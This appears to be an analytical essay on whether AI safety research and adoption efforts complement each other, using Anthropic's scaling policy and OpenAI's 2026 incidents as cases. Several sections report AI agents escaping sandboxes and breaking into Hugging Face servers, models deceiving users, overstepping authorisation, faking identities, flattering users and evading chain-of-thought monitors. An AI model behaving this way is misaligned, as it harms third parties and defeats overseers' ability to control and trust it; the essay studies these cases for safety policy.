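Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the current version, lists the policy's role as a "forcing function" among its past successes. It says that safety work is hard to prioritize enough without a public goal, because the work needs several parts of the company to cooperate and can conflict with immediate commercial priorities. This is the company's account of its own policy, but it is plausible, since a product team would normally resist an alignment tax that raises running costs by 23.7%.

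Even so, Anthropic had other reasons to use the classifiers. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that many recruits joined because of some responsible practice the company was known for. The company has also made costly safety decisions that no pledge required. In November 2026 it delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay.

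Anthropic would probably have used the classifiers eventually even without the policy, but it would have had much less reason to have them running on the day it released Claude Opus 4, before it knew whether the model needed them.

### Would the policy have held without the classifiers?

If Anthropic had reached May 2025 with only the prototype, it could have refused almost half of its traffic, held back its best model, or decided that weaker measures met the standard. The last option would have been tempting, because Anthropic both wrote the standard and judged its own compliance. It could also have used a general-purpose model as the filter, which needs no special training, but when Sharma and colleagues tried this, it cost more to run than their classifiers and refused more harmless requests.

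Later changes to the policy offer a partial test. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, ended the commitment to pause if the required safeguards were not ready. Under the current version, 3.4, Anthropic still promises classifiers at least as robust as the first ones. But for more dangerous abilities, such as automating AI research, it only recommends that the whole industry adopt much stronger protection against theft of the weights. That protection would be roughly Security Level 4 on a scale from the research organisation RAND, which is meant to keep out even well-resourced attackers. Anthropic's own plan at that threshold includes "moonshot" research projects on security.

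Anthropic kept the requirement it already knew how to meet and gave up a firm commitment to one that still needed research. This is what we would expect if commitments last only when research makes them practical to keep.

Anthropic instead cites competition. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. One executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead" (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*). The two explanations overlap. A safeguard puts a company behind its rivals only if it is slow or expensive to introduce, so cheaper security would have made the old commitment easier to keep.

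### How much the commitments bind

Well before 2026, critics had accused Anthropic of retreating. A post titled *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum the day Claude Opus 4 launched. The version of the policy then in force was eight days old and excluded theft by employees with access to the systems that handle the model weights, even though they are among the people best placed to steal the weights.

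The 2026 rewrite drew more criticism. According to thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and some concluded that such promises from any AI company were worthless. The person who led the rewrite defended it in a forum post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, saying that some of the old requirements had distorted the company's safety work. GovAI, an AI governance research group, points out in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place. But outsiders who had relied on the pause commitment lost the assurance that the company would stop if future protections were not ready.

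In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) notes that the old commitment also let Anthropic lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without them, and calls this a relaxation of commitments. The new policy includes promises that depend on what competitors do. For example, if Anthropic has a clear lead with a highly capable model, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. These promises resemble the conditional pledges in the two-funder game, but Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether a condition has been met.

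In 2025, before the rewrite, Stelling and colleagues rated twelve company frameworks. Anthropic's scored highest, at only 34%. The median was 18%, and a framework combining the companies' best practices would have scored 54%. Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened commitments between versions without a clear justification. Yet Anthropic introduced an expensive safeguard under its framework. A company with a low score may therefore still act, but outsiders have little basis for predicting what it will do.

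They also have few ways to check what it has done. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that publishing more information won't solve this, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. It calls for independent auditors with access to private records, but says that the two most demanding of its four levels of audit are not yet feasible.

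### What state laws add

Three American states have begun to give these frameworks legal force. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish one and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers (2026), in *New York RAISE Act*. A similar Illinois law also takes effect at the start of 2027 and is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

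A fine for breaking a published commitment makes the commitment more credible, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less. A developer that says it "may consider" a pause can hardly violate its framework by not pausing. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is also only 0.2% of that. The fines may not apply to everything in Anthropic's policy, because the company uses separate documents to comply with laws such as SB 53.

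Another problem is that a developer's own staff currently decide whether its safeguards are good enough, and outsiders mostly have to take their word for it. The Illinois audits could help, because an auditor with enough access could check whether the classifiers are running where Anthropic says they are and whether they still perform as well as the first version.

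## A release withheld after alignment tests: OpenAI in 2026

OpenAI, too, relies on its own staff to judge whether a model is safe enough to release. In April 2025 they released an update that made GPT-4o more flattering, despite their testers' doubts. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model fell short on safety (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). The Wall Street Journal had reported the decision earlier that day.

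### What the tests found

*'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. One tested whether it stayed within what it was authorised to do, and the other tested how it reported its actions. By Ray's account, Jain described high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond the original request without checking back. The two faults are worse together because a user can correct an agent that oversteps and admits it, but may never learn about a step that the agent conceals.

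The model missed OpenAI's own standard. Jain compared it with its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, which suggests that the standard was at least partly that a new model should not behave worse than the one it replaces. Such a standard depends on how well the older model behaves, and GPT-6 Astra had problems too. The UK's AI Security Institute had just reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models, as Jackson (2026) notes in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*. It invented identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. The model often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, which makes the result harder to interpret, but it also attacked targets that it had stated were real.

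### Who decided, and what it cost

Jackson calls the decision "seemingly unilateral" and objects that no private company should be making it. OpenAI's board has a Safety and Security Committee that oversees risk management. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano joined it on 9 September. He wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to make the risk of losing control of AI acceptably low. Jain gave the public explanation for shelving the model, so it is unclear what part, if any, the committee played.

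OpenAI gave up a model that people expected to be much better at working without human help, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). The news came the day before DevDay, OpenAI's event for developers, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic. But the loss was limited, because OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra only weeks earlier and still had a new product to sell. It also planned to build later versions on the same base model (the network before its final stages of training).

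The wait for a successor was also short. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, two and a half to seven weeks after GPT-6.1 would have appeared. The accompanying *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on what OpenAI calls "blocker deception", so deception remained part of the safety assessment. The release shows that OpenAI judged the new model good enough, but whether the delay made the product safer depends on how GPT-6.2 compares with GPT-6 Astra on the two evaluations that GPT-6.1 failed.

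### The break-in at Hugging Face

Over the summer, OpenAI had become much readier to stop its own work after its models broke out of a test. In July 2026 it was measuring how well several models could find and exploit software flaws. The models worked as agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that should have kept them off the internet, and ran without all the safeguards of OpenAI's public products. The test had 898 problems, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Some of those 198 may have had no solution.

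Agents kept looking for answers by getting onto the internet, exchanging notes on an improvised message board and searching other companies' systems. They broke into Hugging Face servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the break-in mainly to an internal research model and calls it a "warning shot". About 700 agents took part, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*. Some other agents saw the message board and declined to join in.

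Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI came forward five days later (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). On 26 August OpenAI published its findings, and the independent research organisations METR and Redwood Research published their own investigation of the models' behaviour.

OpenAI had received warnings before July. In late May, an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call decided that the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The company also had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, but did not run them on these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that these monitors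 would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The estimate is for the August version of the monitoring system, so the July version might have done less well.

OpenAI failed to use one tool and to act on the results of another. Better research might have produced stronger sandboxes, since the agents got out through previously unknown flaws. But the existing tools could have limited the damage if somebody had switched them on and stopped the run.

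### What OpenAI spent afterwards

OpenAI set out its response in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and in its account of the incident.

| Area | What changed |
|---|---|
| **Training** | A two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by reward) on models meant for release, with the largest planned run still on hold in late August |
| **Monitoring** | Compulsory for all training by reward and all evaluations in which capable models use tools |
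| **Staff** | Some moved to security, safety and alignment |
| **Serious alerts** | Staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false |

Under the rule on alerts, staff now need a reason to let an evaluation continue. This reverses the default that failed in June, when they let the evaluation continue because they saw no need to stop it.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the activity it monitors. This is a substantial alignment tax, comparable to the 23.7% that Anthropic's first practical classifiers added to running costs. OpenAI also extended monitoring to customers' use of GPT-6 Astra whenever the model uses tools. A company spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the incident and the extra safety work had delayed the model by some weeks.

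The effort continued into the autumn. On the day the GPT-6.1 decision became public, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run of this kind. In November it began hosting outside assessors from four organisations, as it explains in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. That month, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* also set out safeguards for each stage of a model's life, from sandboxes during research to alignment tests and close monitoring once the company's own staff use the model.

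OpenAI attributed the slowdown to both the incident and early evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on catastrophic risks. However, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

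There is good evidence that the break-in raised demand for safety work at the company that caused it, but little evidence yet that it did so elsewhere. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic insisted in August that its safeguards were good enough for it not to slow down. Anthropic did delay training its next model in November, but its chief executive said that no incident had prompted the delay.

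More monitoring does not guarantee proportionally more safety. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model controls its written reasoning better than its predecessor did and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. The model can sometimes evade the monitors when testers tell it to. OpenAI made chain-of-thought monitoring compulsory just as it was becoming less reliable, which makes research on other ways of checking models more valuable.

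### The same result, a different decision

An invented example shows how much a test's value depends on the company's willingness to act. Suppose a company develops 100 models, of which 20 are dangerously misaligned. Its test flags 15 of those 20 and wrongly flags 5 of the other 80, so three in four flagged models are dangerous. The company loses 6 units each time it holds back a flagged model to repair it.

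If the company expects to lose 4 units from a dangerous release, its expected loss from releasing a flagged model is 0.75 × 4 = 3 units. That is less than 6, so the company files the result and releases the model. After a public incident, it expects to lose 20 units from a dangerous release through lost customers, lawsuits and regulation. The expected loss from releasing a flagged model rises to 15 units, so the company withholds the model.

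Suppose also that each dangerous release does 100 units of harm to other people, and that repairing the model prevents this harm. The table gives the harm averted across all 100 models. It includes results for a better test, which flags 18 of the 20 dangerous models and still flags 5 sound ones.

| | Company expects to lose 4 | Company expects to lose 20 |
|---|---|---|
| **Existing test** | 0 | 1,500 |
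| **Better test** | 0 | 1,800 |

The existing test goes from worthless to very valuable even though nobody has improved it. The better test adds nothing in the first column and 300 units in the second, so a funder who estimated the value of test research before the incident would have to redo the estimate afterwards.

A more convincing test can sometimes change the decision too. If the company expects to lose 7 units from a dangerous release, it goes ahead when a flag is right three times in four, since the average loss is 5.25, but stops when a flag is always right, since the loss is then 7. If it expects to lose only 4, it goes ahead even when the test is perfect.

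### Why OpenAI acted this time

GPT-6.1 Astra scored below its predecessor on two evaluations, so it may simply have been a worse model. That would explain the bad result better than it explains OpenAI's decision to withhold the release, since OpenAI had released the GPT-4o update even though it was also worse than the version before it. But the stakes had risen since then, because a model that works for longer without supervision can do more damage with the same dishonesty.

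Better tests are another plausible explanation. By early September OpenAI had a new set of alignment evaluations. The GPT-6 Astra card it published that month includes tests of whether the model respects warnings, deceives users about code or a broken search tool, and leaves a planted trap alone during difficult hacking problems. The trap test uses ExploitGym, the set of problems that led to the break-in, so the incident seems to have shaped the research as well as the company's readiness to use it.

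But OpenAI already had tests for deception in 2025, and it could have given them more authority over releases without any scientific discovery. The new tests covered overstepping more directly and may have made the evidence harder to dismiss, but they would not have stopped a release if the company had still treated the results only as information.

OpenAI's commercial and legal risks had grown. Hugging Face had reported the break-in to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible, and members of Congress were alarmed. The August slowdown came just over a week after Senator Bernie Sanders threatened Senate action against companies that did not slow down, according to TechSpot. OpenAI was also preparing to go public, which gave it a reason to avoid another scandal but also to have the best model on the market.

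Jackson expected some people to dismiss the announcement as a publicity stunt, but pointed to signs that investors were reacting badly to talk of safety problems, which makes publicity a poor explanation. Fear of lawsuits is harder to separate from honest concern about the models, because the break-in gave OpenAI's staff reasons for both.

OpenAI could help show whether its release standard rose by publishing how GPT-6.1 scored against GPT-5.6 Sol, the baseline it used for GPT-6 Astra. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. If GPT-6.1 scored between the two, OpenAI held back a model that behaved better than one it had previously accepted, so its standard must have risen. If GPT-6.1 was worse than both, it might have failed the old standard too.

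On the evidence so far, OpenAI's greater willingness to act seems to be the largest part of the explanation. Within two months of the break-in, and before GPT-6.1 failed, OpenAI had accepted a training pause, costly monitoring and alignment tests that could block internal use. A single bad model or a better test would not easily explain these steps.

Outsiders cannot tell from one withheld release how often OpenAI releases a model despite a bad score, because they hear about launches and cancellations but not about every result behind them. They also cannot tell what the company would do if repairs took a year and a rival was already ahead, since this delay lasted weeks and GPT-6 Astra was on sale throughout. The decision is also weak evidence about other developers. Jackson argues that Google, SpaceXAI and Meta, which are trying to catch up, have huge incentives to proceed despite safety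 concerns, and a pause by OpenAI gives them a chance to narrow the gap.

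## Does adoption follow research, need separate effort, or cancel it?

The Hugging Face break-in gave OpenAI a stronger reason to use monitors it already had. Years before he joined OpenAI's board, Paul Christiano described two ways to deal with the alignment tax. One is to get developers to accept it, by persuading them individually or by helping them agree to accept it together. The other is to reduce it, by favouring kinds of AI that are easier to align or by making existing kinds easier to align.

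The case for funding alignment research and its adoption together assumes they are complements. If good methods spread without help, as some people think, adoption work would be unnecessary. Others think developers respond to safer methods by taking more risk, which would make the research pointless.

### When one unit of either is enough

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research suggested a simple model in which a developer uses an alignment technique if the pressure to do so is greater than the inconvenience. Pressure comes from the company's leaders and employees, among others. Besides computing costs, the inconvenience may include unfamiliar programming tools, work that AI researchers dislike (such as managing human labellers), or independent testers whose concerns managers would have to take seriously.

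Suppose one unit of research lowers the inconvenience by 1, one unit of adoption work raises the pressure by 1, and the developer adopts the technique as soon as the pressure matches the inconvenience. Adoption counts as 1 and non-adoption as 0.

| | Gap of 1 | Gap of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Research only** | 1 | 0 |
| **Adoption work only** | 1 | 0 |
| **Both** | 1 | 1 |
| **Interaction effect** | −1 | 1 |

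Research and adoption work are substitutes when the gap is 1, so a funder who pays for both wastes half the money. When the gap is 2, they are complements, and all the money is wasted if the funder pays for only one. If the funder assigns probability *p* to a gap of 2 and 1 − *p* to a gap of 1, the expected interaction effect is *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1, so the two are complements on average if *p* is above a half.

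This model treats the technique's benefit as fixed and covers only whether the developer uses it. But research can also make a technique work better. A deception test that catches twice as many lies may do twice as much good, but it does none unless the developer uses it. So research that makes a technique cheaper can replace pressure to adopt it, while research that makes it more effective usually can't.

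Shlegeris thought that almost any existing AI company could be persuaded to do fairly easy things, and that much of the point of applied alignment research was to make techniques easy enough. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* presents a later version of the model, which replaces the yes-or-no choice with a budget, the amount of usefulness the developer will give up for safety. Better techniques provide more safety for each unit of usefulness given up. Total safety is then roughly the budget multiplied by the quality of the techniques, as in the product model, so budget and quality are complements.

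The later version holds only if the developer spends the budget on whatever reduces risk most. That is a reasonable assumption for a careful developer in a hurry, or for one whose safety staff can threaten to quit and can choose what to ask for. But a company under pressure from regulators or the public will spend it on whatever satisfies them, including "safety theater". Redwood Research therefore recommends pressing for particular actions as well as for more effort in general, and favouring techniques that outsiders can check and that still work if the company applies them half-heartedly.

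### Safe methods that sell

Training on human feedback is the best example of a safety method that spread without a campaign. *The case for a negative alignment tax* says that every major developer now uses this alignment technique because it makes models more useful, including some developers that seem to care little about alignment. It quotes 2022 Anthropic research in which the training improved the abilities of large models but reduced some abilities of models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters. Anyone who had tested it only on small models would have overestimated the alignment tax.

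If developers gain at least as much from a technique as they give up to use it, the gap in Shlegeris's model is already closed and adoption work adds nothing. The essay expresses hope for more techniques like this. In its survey of over 100 grant-funded alignment researchers, about 65% disagreed that advancing capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive.

Commenters on the essay raised two good objections. First, human feedback can teach a model both to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests, and users often complain about the refusals. A developer that trained only for helpfulness would probably lose no capability, so developers have a commercial motive to adopt only part of the technique. The GPT-4o update shows the danger, since OpenAI added more feedback from users and the model began flattering them. Second, a method can make today's AI more useful while safe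 versions of much more powerful AI remain harder to build than dangerous ones.

Market incentives to invest in safety may also fall on the wrong company. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a provider that sells access to a language model to competing businesses, such as travel agencies using it as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice, the agency bears the cost. An agency that makes its chatbot safer lowers its own costs and takes business from its rivals, so competition generally leads the agencies to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits. The provider may invest too little, because it has to bargain over its fees and doesn't receive the whole benefit of a safer model.

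Tsoy's model deliberately excludes catastrophic risks and covers only everyday errors. A travel agency will notice when customers complain about bad advice, but it has little reason to pay for protection against a disaster that would mostly hurt other people. The argument that developers want safe products therefore applies much better to chatbots that embarrass their owners than to loss of control.

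Methods have reached products at very different speeds. Anthropic used its classifiers within months of publishing the research. It added a text watermark only in response to European law, and OpenAI added a sycophancy test only after a public embarrassment, more than two years after researchers published the first such tests. Three cases can't establish an average, but the method adopted fastest came from inside the company that used it, while the other two were adopted under outside pressure.

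### Would developers pay ten per cent?

*Reshaping the AI Industry* argues for separate adoption work with a thought experiment in which someone finds a reliable solution to the alignment problem, but it adds 10% to the computing needed to train any model or is a little tricky to set up. The essay argues that probably not everyone in the field would use it. Leading companies would probably promise to start once their models seemed dangerous, then misjudge when that was. The solution might also be a collection of untidy fixes that researchers have to adjust for each new model, which they won't do carefully unless they believe it matters.

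Two companies have since accepted extra costs of roughly 20% for much less than a full solution, Anthropic for its first practical classifiers and OpenAI for its monitoring. These costs differ from the one in the thought experiment, but they suggest that it was too pessimistic. Both companies were under pressure, though, since Anthropic was meeting a written policy and OpenAI had just had a break-in.

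Promises are one source of pressure, and these two companies have a mixed record of keeping them.

| Promise | What happened |
|---|---|
| **Anthropic, 2023:** protect models that might help people make weapons | Kept when Claude Opus 4 came out in May 2025 |
| **Anthropic, 2023:** pause if the required safeguards are not ready | Withdrawn in February 2026 |
| **OpenAI and others, 2023:** develop ways to identify AI-made content | OpenAI built a text watermark but did not release one until October 2026 |
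| **OpenAI, 2025:** add sycophancy tests to its release process | A test appeared about three months later |

OpenAI arguably kept the third promise, because it had promised only to develop a method, not to use it. The companies acted promptly on two of the promises, both of which concerned methods they could already build without too great a burden. Anthropic dropped the promise under which it might have had to stop development indefinitely. Research seems to have made promises easier to keep, as we'd expect if research and adoption are complements, though four promises from two companies are weak evidence.

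Money for adoption can also be wasted. *Reshaping the AI Industry* warns that lobbying may produce badly aimed bans full of loopholes, and that compulsory safety committees are useless if their members always say yes. It recommends small, precise campaigns whose success or failure is easy to judge. It also notes that experts seldom respond to an argument they have already heard, so telling AI researchers again that AI is dangerous may achieve very little.

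### When only the cautious pay

Some advocates of moving money into policy argue that research without enforcement does harm. In their view, each new safeguard slows the cautious developers who adopt it but not the reckless ones who ignore it. The reckless developers then attract more investment and use their better models to build the next ones, so they pull further ahead. As a result, a more reckless developer leads the field than if the safeguard had not existed.

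Small differences in growth rate can matter a lot if progress compounds. Suppose two developers start with equal capability. If the reckless one doubles its capability every year and the cautious one grows by 80%, the cautious one has 73% of its rival's capability after three years and 35% after ten. A funder who believed this would want a rule that binds every developer before funding the next safeguard that slows development.

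The argument depends on safeguards slowing down the companies that use them, and its proponents consider this perhaps its weakest step. They acknowledge that the top developers have had similar capabilities so far despite their different standards. A safeguard that attracts customers would instead help the companies that use it, and one that takes little money or effort to use would barely slow them down.

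Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modelled what happens when outsiders help some developers more than others. Each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance, which raises its chance of winning a race, and safety. Its safety is

$$s = A\,X_s^{\alpha}\,p^{-\theta},$$

where *X*ₛ is the computing spent on safety, *p* is performance and *A* is the productivity of safety work. The odds that the developer avoids a disaster are *s* to 1. The exponent θ measures the safety tax, another name for the alignment tax. If it is large, safety becomes much harder to achieve as performance rises.

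Suppose performance and safety both grow with the square root of the computing used for them. If a developer uses four times as much computing for each, its performance doubles and its safety is multiplied by 2 to the power of 1 − θ. The odds of avoiding disaster improve by 41% if θ is 0.5 and fall by half if θ is 2. Jensen and colleagues find that, in this example, cheaper computing makes identical developers less safe when θ is above 1.

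They also find that subsidizing a somewhat more cautious developer often lowers overall safety, because its rival cuts corners to keep up. A very large subsidy raises safety, because a developer with no serious competitor can be careful. In many versions of the model, outsiders improve safety more by helping the developer that worries less about disaster, because a comfortable lead reduces the pressure on it. This counts somewhat against the claim that a reckless leader is the worst outcome.

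These results come from solving the model numerically at many chosen values, so they are not proofs. Jensen and colleagues also varied the price of computing, not the quality of safety methods. Free safety research differs from cheaper computing because it lowers the cost of safety without directly lowering the cost of performance.

### Spending safety on speed

People often respond to protection by taking more risk, which researchers call risk compensation. The standard example, retold in *Alignment Backfire* (2026), is Sam Peltzman's 1975 finding that people drove more aggressively after seatbelt laws were introduced, which offset part of the benefit. Tanzanian teachers who worked less once they had better materials would be a similar case.

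Trager, Bova and colleagues (2022) applied the idea to AI in *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*. Modeling Cooperation, which built the app with them, describes a hypothetical case in *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*. Researchers find a cheap way to align many AI systems and tell every company. Several years later, the systems on sale are as risky as before, because competition led each company to use the discovery to build a more capable system at the old level of risk instead of making the same system safer.

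A simple invented example shows how the whole benefit can disappear. Suppose a developer earns *p* from a system with performance *p*, unless there is a disaster, in which case it earns nothing. Each unit of performance adds *k* to the chance of disaster. The developer's expected earnings are

$$p(1 - kp),$$

which are highest when *p* = 1/(2*k*). The chance of disaster, *kp*, is then 50% whatever *k* is. If research halves *k*, the developer doubles performance and the risk stays the same.

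The table shows the chance of disaster under three conditions.

| Risk added by each unit of performance | No limit | Technology allows at most 10 | A rule allows at most 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| **5%** | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| **2.5%** | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |

Research never lowers the risk if the developer can keep using safety improvements to gain performance. If technology limits performance, the developer uses the first improvement to reach that limit, and the second then lowers the risk. Modeling Cooperation calls this limit a performance boundary and concludes that small safety improvements may help most at companies that don't care about safety, because those companies already build the most capable systems they can.

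In the last column, the rule by itself changes nothing, since the developer would have chosen a performance of 5 anyway. Halving the risk per unit without the rule also leaves the total risk at 50%, but doing both cuts it to 25%. So research and adoption can be complements even when developers would otherwise cancel out the whole benefit of research, provided that adoption includes a limit on what they do with the improvement. A campaign that only got them to install the new method would not reduce the risk.

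The exact cancellation comes from my choice of formula—

the offset would be only partial if extra performance soon lost its value. Modeling Cooperation adds that a better method could in theory raise the total risk, but only under assumptions that are highly unlikely to hold in practice.

An older race model gives a more hopeful answer. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI, which avoids disaster with a probability equal to the team's safety level. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses

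$$s = \frac{\mu}{en},$$

up to a maximum of 1. Here *n* is the number of teams and *e* is their enmity, which is 1 if a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

The model has no term for better safety methods, but one is easy to add. If full safety takes away *t* points instead of 1, the formula becomes μ/(*t* × *e* × *n*), so a lower *t* means more safety. With four teams and everything else equal to 1, the chance of avoiding disaster is 25%. Halving either *t* or the enmity raises it to 50%, and halving both raises it to 100%, so the two are complements. With two teams, the chance starts at 50% and halving either one raises it to 100%, so they are substitutes.

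Reducing the resources needed for safety helps in this model because luck fixes each team's capability, so a team cannot use the freed resources to increase it. The risk compensation model allows teams to increase capability this way. An AI company can move computing from safety checks to training, so some offset of the safety benefit is plausible, but its size depends on what companies do with the freed resources.

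### Work that companies would have done anyway

In September 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, some effective altruists made another argument for cancellation. Companies pay for safety work until more of it would no longer be worth the money, so they do less if outsiders do some of the same work. A company that wants 10 units of monitoring and gets 4 for free will pay for 6, and the total remains 10. On this argument, outsiders should fund things that companies would not buy, such as ambitious alignment research, ways to verify a treaty, or policy advocacy.

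The second part of the argument is that visible failures make companies and governments take risks more seriously, so safety work that prevents a small failure may also prevent the response to it. The argument's proponents say this has limits. Small failures can prompt work that prevents bigger ones, but once AI systems can take over, the next failure might leave nobody able to respond.

The first part assumes that each company wants a fixed amount of safety and that outside work can replace its own. But a company may buy more monitoring if research makes it cheaper, and public tools can reach companies that would have bought nothing. Suppose three of twelve developers would each pay for 10 units of safety and the other nine for none. A free tool then provides 4 units to each developer that uses it. The first three stay at 10, but the other nine rise to 4, so the total goes from 30 to 66.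 That gain depends on the nine using the tool, which adoption work is meant to bring about.

Research can provide warnings without the damage an incident causes, as the tests of GPT-6.1 Astra did, though OpenAI might not have acted on those warnings without the earlier break-in. Letting small failures happen would still be harmful, and it would be an unreliable way to create pressure because an incident may change little at other companies.

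*The case for stopping AI safety research* makes a related, older complaint that safety research gives companies free help and speeds up AI development. One commenter replied that more than ten times as many people work on capabilities as on safety, so even if every safety researcher switched to capabilities, capabilities would advance less than 10% faster. The commenter calculated that the loss would be much larger if safety researchers stopped publishing and that slowed their own work by half. The calculation assumes that both groups are equally productive, but a single safety method, such as training on human feedback, can help products far out of proportion to the number of safety researchers.

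### How people and firms race

Laboratory evidence on risk compensation in AI races is thin. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and had a higher immediate payoff. Unsafe choices also raised the chance that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

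Fernández Domingos and Han found no significant difference in how safely players behaved when the maximum risk was 60% and when it was 90%. If players had fully compensated for lower risk, they would have behaved less safely at 60%. They chose the unsafe option more often at 10%, but after the first round the direct effect of risk was not significant once the analysis controlled for earlier moves. The best predictor of an unsafe choice was an unsafe choice by the opponent in the previous round, which raised the odds by about 90% in one analysis. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks.

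These patterns are tentative, because the researchers looked for them after the hypotheses they had registered in advance failed. The setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risks, whereas an AI disaster could hurt everyone. If the patterns hold for companies, getting one developer to visibly adopt a safeguard would make its rivals more willing to do the same. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) found that language models given the same game follow more extreme policies than people do, so simulated players may not show whether the patterns hold.

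Economists have also asked when companies would slow down of their own accord. In the model of Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety advances at a fixed speed *g*, a fraction of the firms' top speed. If either firm gets ahead of safety, both face a risk of disaster that would end their profits. With a constant risk λ, both prefer keeping pace with safety to racing together when

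$$\lambda > (1-g)(\alpha-\beta),$$

where α is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. If α − β is 0.2 and safety advances at half the top speed, the risk has to exceed 10% a year. If safety advances at nine-tenths of the top speed, 2% is enough, because the firms give up much less by waiting.

Better safety research thus makes restraint more attractive, contrary to the offset view. But Fudenberg and Koh find that even very fast safety progress does not rule out racing. At some levels of risk, each firm races only because it expects the other to, much like the two funders who both hold back. Restraint is also harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), a related model by the same economists, firms with little trust in each other always race until disaster, while those with moderate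 trust may stop or race.

Restraint in turn makes research more valuable. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if developers replace their models twice as quickly, researchers have half as long to use each generation for safety work. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) notes that extra time helps only if research turns it into protection. A short delay adds a lot of safety when research is productive, but the same gain could take years when research is weak. This makes a strong case that research and slowing down, at least, are complements.

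### Telling the views apart

The figures people quote for safety work don't show how money is divided between technical research and adoption. *Reshaping the AI Industry* puts the ratio of safety research to other AI research at 1 to 49, and the reply to the case for stopping safety research puts the ratio of people at less than 1 to 10. Advocates of policy work say it is much shorter of money than technical research, but that is their judgement, not a record of spending. One clear shift is that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early funder of alignment research, stopped funding it to concentrate on advocacy, because its leaders thought the research would come too late.

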